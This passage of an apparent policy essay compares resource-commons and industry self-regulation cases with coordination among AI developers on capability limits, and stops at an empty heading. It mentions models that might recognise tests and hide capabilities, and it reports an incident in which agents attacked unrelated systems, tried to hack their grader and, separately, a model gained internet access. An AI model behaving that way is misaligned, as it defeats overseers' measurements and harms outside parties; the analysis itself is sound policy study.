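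Kansas lacked a usable limit on existing wells. Under state law, older water rights take priority, so officials could shut down newer wells to protect older ones, but doing so could enrage neighbours and damage the local economy. Burke Griggs, who helped write a later law, called the result "economic paralysis" in Circle of Blue's *With Locals at the Helm, Kansas Charts New Course for Groundwater Management*. The groundwater districts, which date from 1972, had rules on the spacing of wells and closed areas to further drilling, so they could keep newcomers out, unlike the fishers of Mawelle. But until 2013 no district had restricted pumping from an existing well.

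Better information would probably not have changed this. Perez-Quesada and Hendricks found in *Lessons from local governance and collective action efforts to manage irrigation withdrawals* that groundwater users generally consider themselves well enough informed and that most farmers agree on the need to slow the decline. Yet when water-rights holders in the western district voted on a 20 percent cut in 2014, the plan did not win a majority. A 2017 survey in part of the southwest also went against mandatory limits, although only 70 of 465 water users replied.

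### What a binding limit added in Sheridan 6

Farmers did adopt a limit in Sheridan 6, a heavily depleted area of 99 square miles in the northwest. *Sheridan County (SD-6)*, a chronology by the local groundwater district (GMD4), begins with a November 2008 meeting where irrigators saw graphs of their falling water levels. They had agreed on a draft plan by January 2011, but then asked the district not to adopt it until the state passed a law designed for such local plans. The governor signed that law in April 2012, and the limits took effect in January 2013.

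Each irrigator could apply 55 inches of water over five years, an average of 11 inches a year, down from 14. A farmer could still use 14 inches in a drought year by averaging 10.25 in the other four, and could trade allocations with others in the area. The state enforced the limit on all irrigators, including those who had opposed it.

Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, estimate that the limit reduced water use by 26 percent. They compared wells in the area with wells two to five miles outside the boundary, whose owners had the same kind of meters, the same annual survey, and similar weather and crop prices. Farmers achieved most of the reduction by putting less water on the same crops.

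The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a farmer with land on both sides of the boundary could have moved some pumping outside. But Whittemore and colleagues got nearly the same answer without using neighbouring wells. Pumping inside the area was 36 percent lower in 2013–2022 than in 2002–2012, and 24 to 25 percent lower after they adjusted for rainfall, so about a third of the apparent saving was due to the weather.

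They applied the same rainfall adjustment elsewhere in western Kansas:

| Area | Limit on pumping | Change in irrigation water use, allowing for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan 6 | Binding, about 20% below past use, from 2013 | −24 to −25% |
| Northwestern district as a whole | Binding, but above average use, from 2018 | No significant change |
| Wichita County | Voluntary plans from 2017, binding limit from 2021 | −39.5% |
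| Southwestern district | No binding local limit; some voluntary plans and retired water rights | −12 to −13%, on four years of data |

The northwestern district had a limit, meters and state enforcement, but it set the limit so high that only the heaviest irrigators had to cut back. Wichita County is harder to explain. Its farmers made the largest cut, and they started with a voluntary plan that the state could enforce on those who joined. The aquifer there is so thin that farmers struggle to pump enough water in summer, so scarcity probably forced part of the reduction. The binding limit can't have caused much of it, since GMD1's *WC LEMA Renewal Draft* (2026) reports that pumping in 2021–2025 was significantly below what the limit required.

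Restraint in Sheridan 6 also cost farmers little. Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation*, report that corn yields were about 1 percent lower than those of neighbours outside the area, while cash flow was 33 percent higher, mainly because farmers spent less on energy for pumping. These figures rest on only 31 reports from corn growers. If the figures are right, any farmer with a meter could have made the same saving alone, which raises the question of why they had not done so before the limit. Orduña Alegría and colleagues describe a shift from aiming for the largest harvest to aiming for the largest income. The limit may have led farmers to look for savings that they previously had no pressing reason to seek.

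Even Sheridan 6 has only slowed the decline. The water level fell by 0.6 feet a year in the first decade of the limit, compared with 1.4 feet before. (These figures imply that the decline slowed by 57 percent, though both Whittemore and colleagues and Orduña Alegría and colleagues give 65 percent.) Stabilising the level would take a further cut of almost 19 percent, but farmers have renewed the plan twice without tightening it. Because they chose the limit themselves, the same rule might save less among less willing farmers. Attempts to copy the plan elsewhere in Kansas have had mixed results.

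### Councils without power in Guanajuato

Between 1998 and 2000, the water commission of Guanajuato, a state in central Mexico, set up councils of groundwater users, known as COTAS, for the state's aquifers. The councils had no rule to enforce. Wester, Hoogesteger and Vincent (2009), in *Local IWRM organizations for groundwater regulation*, explain that the commission meant them to become independent bodies through which users would eventually reduce their pumping. But state and federal authorities were struggling over who controlled water, and the councils ended up as advisory bodies that did not reduce extraction.

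Hoogesteger (2018), in *The Ostrich Politics of Groundwater Development and Neoliberal Regulation in Mexico*, followed the councils for 15 years. Users were pumping almost 4,000 million cubic metres a year in 2016, while rain and other sources replaced at most about 3,000 million. Water levels were falling by an average of 2 metres a year, several times faster than in western Kansas. The problem was known. One council calculated that users of its aquifer were taking twice the volume their permits allowed, but it could not order anyone to stop.

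The federal water commission did have that power. The federal government had also banned new wells in parts of the state as early as 1948 and throughout the state by 1983. Yet the number of wells grew from about 2,000 in 1960 to more than 17,000 registered ones, and officials believe the true number is above 20,000. Repeated amnesties let owners register illegal wells. A later system of tradable permits opened another loophole, because a farmer could sell part of a permit to someone who then drilled a new well, and with so little control both could pump as much as they liked.

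Guanajuato also lacked the reliable records of individual use that Kansas had. The law requires every user to have a working meter and report four times a year, but most farm wells have no meter or one that somebody has damaged or altered. The federal commission can make about 300 inspections a year, enough to inspect the average well about once every 67 years. Hoogesteger's fieldwork suggests that bribery is common when an inspector does come. So although users had a fairly good idea of the state of the aquifer, they had very little reliable information about one another's use.

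Wester and colleagues conclude that users could regulate themselves only if the authorities delegated more responsibility to the councils. This is plausible, but delegation might not have been enough, because large commercial growers dominated most of the councils' boards and some councils lobbied for more water for existing users. Such a board might have used greater powers to protect its members' pumping instead of restricting it. An AI industry body that published studies but could not stop a training run would be weak in the same way, and giving it that power would raise the same doubt about whose interests it served.

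### Good data ignored and bad data trusted

The countries that fish for Atlantic bluefin tuna set catch limits through an international commission, ICCAT, which has its own scientific committee. In 2006 the scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes a year from the eastern stock. ICCAT set the 2007 limit at 29,500 tonnes, and the scientists estimated that fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes that year. They based the estimate on the number and capacity of the boats, because countries were reporting much less than their fleets caught.

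Countries in this fishery faced no penalty for overfishing and had no private reason to hold back. A smaller quota would have immediately cost each country's fleet money, while every other fleet would have shared in the benefit of a larger stock. In 2008, outside reviewers appointed by ICCAT said its management of the fishery was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

ICCAT then made cheating harder. It required documents tracing tuna from the boat to the market, put observers on the largest net boats and shortened the fishing season. Governments also faced a proposal from Monaco to ban international trade in the species, which would have cut the fleets off from Japan, their main market. The proposal failed in March 2010, but by then ICCAT had reduced that year's limit to 13,500 tonnes, within the range its scientists advised. The stock recovered faster than many people had expected.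 In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern", and by 2023 ICCAT had raised the limit to about 40,600 tonnes. The recovery wasn't due to the limits alone, since an unusually large number of the tuna hatched in 2003 had survived.

An auditor could check an AI developer's account of its training runs against the chips and electricity the developer had available, much as the scientists checked reported catches against what the boats could land.

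Off Newfoundland, the estimates themselves were wrong. Canada took control of most of the northern cod grounds in 1977 and aimed to limit the catch to about a fifth of the fish each year. Government scientists estimated the stock partly from research surveys and partly from how much commercial trawlers caught per hour. The trawlers' catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank, because cod gather in dense schools and skippers were getting better at finding them. If a stock falls by half and the remaining fish crowd into half the area, a trawler that can find them will catch as much per hour as before, and a scientist who relies on its logbook will see no decline. Inshore fishers, whose fixed traps and nets caught only the cod that came to them, complained of poor catches in the 1980s, but officials gave more weight to the trawlers' catch rates.

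In early 1989 the scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock and that boats had been taking roughly twice the intended share. Returning to the target would have meant a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year. The government feared for jobs in the fishing towns and set the limit at 235,000. It had to close the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and it did not end the closure until 2024.

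The cod fishery failed in both ways, because its managers trusted bad data for about a decade and then overruled better data for three years. Penalties and stricter enforcement would have helped only with the second problem. In the earlier years, the quotas were so high that boats could have destroyed the stock without exceeding them.

Developers who agreed on a capability limit could make the same mistake if their models recognised tests and hid what they could do. Everyone would comply, and the published scores would raise no concern. A second measure helps only if it is likely to go wrong for different reasons, as the inshore catches were, so another test that the models could recognise equally well would add little.

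### Community monitoring as a government programme

In December 2019, India's national government launched Atal Bhujal Yojana, which took up village groundwater monitoring on a far larger scale than APFAMGS had. It had a budget of 60 billion rupees, half of it a World Bank loan, and covered more than 8,000 village councils in seven states. Villagers measure rainfall and well levels, draw up a water budget and use it to plan how to save water and refill the aquifer.

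The programme added a financial reward that the Andhra Pradesh project did not have. State governments receive part of the money only when they meet targets, such as publishing groundwater data, completing village plans, spreading efficient irrigation and slowing the fall in water levels. But farmers decide whether to pump, and many of them still get cheap or free electricity. The programme gives them no private benefit for pumping less, as the payments in Gujarat did.

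The programme also gives more weight to efficient irrigation than to water levels, even though efficient irrigation does not always reduce water use. Earlier efficiency schemes in Kansas failed to cut water use because farmers often used what they saved to irrigate more land or grow crops that needed more water. Guanajuato subsidised piped, sprinkler and drip irrigation on nearly 200,000 hectares, which could have saved 440 million cubic metres a year, but Hoogesteger found no sign of that saving in the state's groundwater balances. Farmers who had installed the new equipment got higher yields but did not pump less. An Indian state could therefore meet its irrigation target, and receive the money for it, without leaving any more water in the ground.

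National figures can't show how well the programme has worked. Hindustan Times' *India’s groundwater improves overall since 2017, but many states log fresh stress* (2026) reports an official assessment that found an improvement since 2017 but renewed stress in several states. The improvement is measured from before the programme began and covers the whole country, most of which is outside the programme. Counts of completed plans can't show this either, since a village can write a plan and keep pumping. A convincing evaluation would compare metered pumping, or at least well levels adjusted for rain, in similar villages inside and outside the programme.

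### Whether the data only needed time

Kansas and the tuna fishery also lend considerable support to a more hopeful reading, in which the years of measurement were useful because the later limits depended on them. The irrigators of Sheridan 6 based their allocations on several years of records, and the state could not have enforced them without meters. When governments finally decided to protect the tuna, their scientists could tell them roughly how far to cut catches. Guanajuato, by contrast, could not have enforced an allocation for each farm even if the councils had gained the power to set one, because nobody knew how much water each farm was using.

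The rest of western Kansas had the same meters and surveys as Sheridan 6, but the data has not led to restraint everywhere. The southwestern district still has no binding local limit, although its water level fell by 47 feet between 1996 and 2022. Orduña Alegría and colleagues attribute Sheridan 6's success partly to its small number of water-rights holders, strong local leadership and the possibility that the state would otherwise impose harsher rules. The tuna fleets faced a similar threat from the proposed trade ban. In both cases, the data helped people choose a limit once they had another reason to want one.

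Waiting is also safe only if the resource can survive the delay. The tuna recovered and Sheridan 6 still has water, but Newfoundland's cod fishery stayed closed for 32 years after its managers delayed a cut for three years. The process in Sheridan 6 was fairly quick for groundwater management, but it still took 50 months from the first meeting to the first allocation. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI models can complete would double 13 or 14 times in 50 months. That pace may not last, but even at a quarter of it, models would be far more capable by the time a limit took effect if developers began negotiating it only after an alarming result.

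## Competing companies that shared data about themselves

Sugar refiners in the United States and concrete makers in Denmark resemble AI developers more closely than farmers do, because they competed for the same customers. In both industries, data about rivals helped firms refrain from cutting prices, so customers paid more.

### The Sugar Institute

In 1927, American cane sugar refiners had far more capacity than they could use and were taking customers from one another with secret discounts. That December, 14 of the 15 refiners formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Its members agreed to sell only at openly announced prices and terms, but the Institute never set prices or production quotas. Its other rules made hidden discounts easier to detect. For instance, a refiner could invoice good sugar as water-damaged and sell it cheaply to a favoured customer, so members had to report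 the details of every sale of damaged sugar. Brokers who sold sugar could not also run warehouses, because free storage was another way to disguise a discount.

*The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) reports that within a year the refiners had doubled their Lerner index, the share of the price above the cost of producing one more unit. Much of the evidence comes from the private notes of Louis Placé, a vice president of one refinery, who attended the meetings and wrote candidly for about six colleagues.

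Each member could refuse to file any report that it had not approved. The refiners therefore shared some kinds of data much more readily than others:

| What refiners reported | What other members saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Production, deliveries and stocks | Industry totals, with some figures by state | Members shared them every week |
| Sales | Totals, and eventually only for members that reported | The Institute gave up in May 1930 |
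| Sugar sold but not yet delivered | Each refiner's figures | Members discussed them at a weekly meeting |

The largest firms were the least willing to report sales. American Sugar Refining, with a quarter of the market, could judge demand fairly well from its own sales and would have revealed more than it learned. When the Institute began sharing the totals only with firms that reported, some cooperated for a while. But each departure made the totals less useful as a guide to the market and more revealing about the remaining firms, so others left too. In the end, only four small southern refiners were still reporting. A leading AI developer would have a similar reason to refuse, since it can already judge roughly where the frontier is from its own models.

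The Institute never audited the production figures, yet Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone had falsified them. Customs records showed how much raw sugar was arriving, and brokers and customers could see part of each refiner's business, so a false figure would have had to fit all of this evidence to be believed. Genesove and Mullin did find signs of falsification in the reports on undelivered sugar, which members used to catch firms that let favoured customers take delivery late. Firms were evidently more tempted to misreport figures that could be used against them individually.

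When the Institute did investigate, it needed outsiders. One refiner, Godchaux, called an Institute employee biased and barred him from its offices. Godchaux later withdrew permission for an audit of its own stocks because the Institute did not know where a rival was storing sugar.

Members who suspected cheating brought their evidence to the weekly meetings. In one case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but Placé examined it and concluded it was only part of the refiner's bookkeeping. The Institute told the members about the error, and nobody retaliated. Handling false alarms this way cost less than the automatic price wars in Green and Porter's model.

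Even proven cheating seldom ended cooperation. A refiner that was caught usually stopped, often after blaming a broker. If it kept cheating, the others copied that violation but followed the remaining rules. They threatened to abandon the whole code only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread. Refiners were also expected to tell the others before departing from a rule, so that nobody would mistake the change for an attack.

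The Institute had no such influence over outsiders. Imports of refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent by 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. If a few AI developers agreed to slow down, they could similarly lose customers to other developers, whose models would also add to the danger.

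### Danish concrete

The Danish concrete makers had no institute and no known agreement. They posted list prices publicly but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 percent. In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants and publish them by firm. It expected builders to shop around and drive prices down.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that prices instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. At four plants serving the city of Aarhus, prices jumped by 20 to 25 percent between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Prices there had varied by up to 30 percent around the average before publication, but by the end they varied by only 2 to 4 percent.

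Albaek and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices were flat, and cement had become cheaper. The timing and the convergence of prices fit their explanation well. Once firms could see their rivals' real prices, they could no longer keep discounts secret, so they had less to gain from offering them. However, the authority refused to give the researchers its data from before January 1994, and they had none from regions where it did not publish prices, so they could not rule out every other cause. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

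Albaek and colleagues also explain why a trade association might not have been able to do the same job. A firm that wants to give secret discounts also wants to misreport its prices. Members would therefore not trust one another's reports without costly monitoring, whereas the authority's figures came from invoices.

These cases suggest that detailed, trustworthy data on each firm can sustain restraint when restraint raises the firms' combined profits. The Chilean students who saw one another's results in the pool game would also have earned more if they had all held back, but they overused the pool. One likely reason is that the concrete makers, unlike the students, were few, expected to compete for years and could quickly match a price cut.

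A slowdown could also be profitable for AI developers. Suppose a leading model earns $500 million a month until a better one replaces it. If a better model appears every four months, each model earns $2 billion. If all developers agreed to wait eight months, each model would earn $4 billion, and the companies would pay for half as many training runs. This would give them a selfish reason to keep the agreement, although any one of them could gain by releasing early. The extra profit would come from customers who had to wait longer for better models, so competition authorities would be suspicious.

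### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators shared data to improve safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission reported that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong common interest because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

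INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators. An INPO executive says in American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that when inspectors find a serious enough gap, they document it and its causes and work with the plant to close it. INPO also sends reports on accidents and near misses, with recommendations, to the whole industry, so an operator can correct a fault that it has not yet discovered in its own plant.

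INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), so the head of a poorly rated plant has to face peers who know its rating. Michael Morris, who chaired a large power company, said he always knew what was happening at its nuclear plant but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when setting them.

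The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with the power to inspect plants, fine operators and shut reactors down. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which draws on Rees's work, reports that INPO has twice passed its own assessment to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

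It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would be equally hard to evaluate.

Nuclear operators also had less to lose from openness than AI developers do. Government regulation limited competition between them, and an operator did not lose customers by teaching another how to prevent a pump failure. An AI developer that explains how it made a model safer may also reveal how it made the model more capable.

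### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a similar programme without outside inspectors or penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. Favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association launched the programme, called Responsible Care, and required all its members to take part.

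Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution called for continuing reductions but did not specify their size, so a company could comply by redesigning its factories or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes.

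King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

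Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company that expects trouble reducing its pollution may join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, Responsible Care becomes easier for the company to join, but the pressure does not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. If the programme works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner after the company joins.

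On average, the programme made no difference. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable non-members, which would cancel more than a year of the average decline. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always hold within a company. Still, two quite different analyses found no benefit from the programme in the years before 2002, when it began requiring outside certification.

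In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. INPO's members faced the threat of regulation, and its inspectors visited their plants. Responsible Care began without inspectors or a dependable penalty. A group of AI developers that each graded their own safety and sent the results to a trade body would be in much the same position as Responsible Care was when it began.

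### Publishing pollution figures

Both studies of Responsible Care relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created after Bhopal. Since 1987, factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals have had to report how much of each they release. The government publishes the figures by plant, so residents, journalists and investors can compare a factory with its neighbours. The law that created the inventory requires disclosure but does not limit emissions.

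The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, the publicly traded companies named in them lost an average of about $4 million in market value that day. Investors may react in the opposite way to AI developers, because a measurement showing that a model is more dangerous may also show that it is more valuable.

King and Lenox found that the chemical industry's reported emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Disclosure probably caused some of the drop, but other environmental rules were tightening at the same time, and there was no obvious comparison group because every large factory had to report.

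Some of the reported reduction may also not have happened, since factories estimate their own releases. In 2006, Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the government's air monitors for 12 chemicals. The readings did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a factory lied.

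They therefore also tested the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, whereas people who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, which are both heavily regulated, the monitor readings followed the expected pattern but the factories' reports did not. This suggests that the reports were least accurate for the chemicals that regulators watched most closely.

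Honest reporters can also make the data misleading. The inventory asks each plant for its output relative to the previous year, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Careful reporters may also look dirtier than careless ones, and King and Lenox acknowledge that this could have made Responsible Care's members look worse. An AI developer could likewise look worse than its competitors merely because it tested its models harder and found more dangerous capabilities.

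### Whether the law lets rivals agree to slow down

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits, but they do weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

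European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI development would also have rivals hold back a technology, though its purpose would be to make the public safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made the public less safe. EU law exempts an agreement if the companies can show that it promotes economic or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable and that substantial competition remains. An agreement to develop AI more slowly might not meet the first condition unless safer models counted as progress.

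Sharing information is easier to justify, but its legality depends on how it is done. In 1921 the US Supreme Court ruled against lumber companies whose association circulated the price and buyer of every sale. In 1925 it allowed flooring makers to exchange data, partly because their association summarised the figures first and made the summaries public. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the Sugar Institute may have pooled most of its figures to comply with these rulings.

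For AI developers, the data that best supports restraint is therefore also the most legally risky to share. Combined totals are safer but do not show who is cheating. The Andhra Pradesh farmers could discuss what each planned to plant, but competition authorities are particularly wary of rivals who exchange future plans. A developer runs much less risk if it publishes its own past measurements, warns others about a security flaw or joins its rivals in asking for legislation. Sending confidential plans to an independent auditor would be safer than sending them to a competitor, but it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

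Informal approval from the government offers limited protection against prosecution. Before the refiners launched the Sugar Institute, they consulted the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who had no objection but warned that the government might still prosecute. It sued in 1931, and in 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against the Institute's main practices. The members then dissolved the Institute.

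A government could give AI developers firmer backing by setting a limit in law, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. It could also exempt a supervised agreement from competition law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust suits. An exemption for AI could cover a capability limit and the checks needed to enforce it, but not agreements about prices or customers.

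Amodei's plan, published in September 2026, relies on government help of this kind. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. But Anthropic could commit to the plan's first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

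## What AI developers have done after measuring

AI developers began promising in 2023 to act on the results of their own tests, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held something back. Every leading company measures its models, so there is no control group to show what they would have done without measuring. But it is still possible to ask whether each delay came just after a test result, an accident, a government order or a move by a rival.

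### Safety frameworks in practice

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. Test results have since triggered some of the promised safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters on questions about biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but after testing it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with similar precautions, although it had no firm evidence that the product could help a novice make a biological weapon.

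Companies have also changed their rules when the rules were about to apply. About a week before Anthropic released Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model was about to trigger, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since few companies could stop such a thief, but a limit is weak if the company it binds can change it when about to cross it.

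Other changes made a company's promises depend on what its rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell short. *Time* magazine reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

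Ostrom's irrigators also made their restraint depend on other people's, but they started from a common rule and could see whether their neighbours were keeping it. OpenAI's clause describes only when the company might do less. Anthropic's clause has a different weakness, because if two companies adopted it and each sincerely believed it was in second place, neither would have to delay. Comparable measurements could settle which company was ahead, but the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published cannot, because they are on different scales.

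A company can also stay below a threshold through how it interprets its own evidence. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover, among other things, the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

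Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

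In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later compared METR's subsequent findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company also seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen among defensible readings of uncertain evidence and published one in which its models had not crossed these thresholds. Nobody in the dispute accused it of inventing a number.

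### What prompted the delays of 2026

| When | What the company held back | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Its own findings about the model's hacking ability |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models | A US government order |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably an accident, in which its agents attacked outside systems |
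| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An accident, in which a research model gained limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic postponed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in research | No incident, according to the company; METR had reported on its rate of progress 25 days before the announcement |

The Mythos restriction is the clearest case of a measurement leading to restraint. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in hacking, and limited access to organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear progress in finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released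 Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company therefore kept this level of ability from general users for about two months.

There is no sign that sharing measurements affected that decision. Anthropic tested its own model and acted on what it found, and it would have had the same reasons to do so if no rival had seen the results. It also had a way to use the model while it waited.

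The Commerce Department used export controls to force the June withdrawal three days after Fable 5 came out, as *Lawfare* described in October. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In both cases, the government secured a restriction that no rival could have brought about by responding to published capability measurements.

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of control. In the Hugging Face incident, named after the company whose systems were attacked, a large group of OpenAI's agents conducted cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI announced its August pause eight days before METR published an investigation of the incident, so the incident was probably the reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explained that it paused in September because a research model had gained limited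 access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

An accident like this gives a developer a private motive to pause, which a capability score does not. The obvious time to resume is after the developer has repaired the fault. A company that paused because a general capability score had risen would have more trouble deciding when it was safe to continue.

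Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing in September, between OpenAI's pauses. He wrote that calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

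In this case, information from one company did affect another. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the accident had been its own, much as nuclear operators treat a fault at someone else's plant. But the information was a detailed account of a failure, and he could not have learned from a rival's capability score how the rival's agents behaved when trying to finish a task.

### The White House Accord

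On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division is xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the government was considering making the terms binding.

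These terms cover how a company supervises its work but let it decide how fast to go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In that respect the Accord resembles Responsible Care in its early years, when chemical companies followed a common code but set their own targets. But the Accord requires outside auditors, which the chemical industry did not do for more than a decade. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The companies would therefore choose their auditors before knowing those standards.

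### METR's assessment of Anthropic

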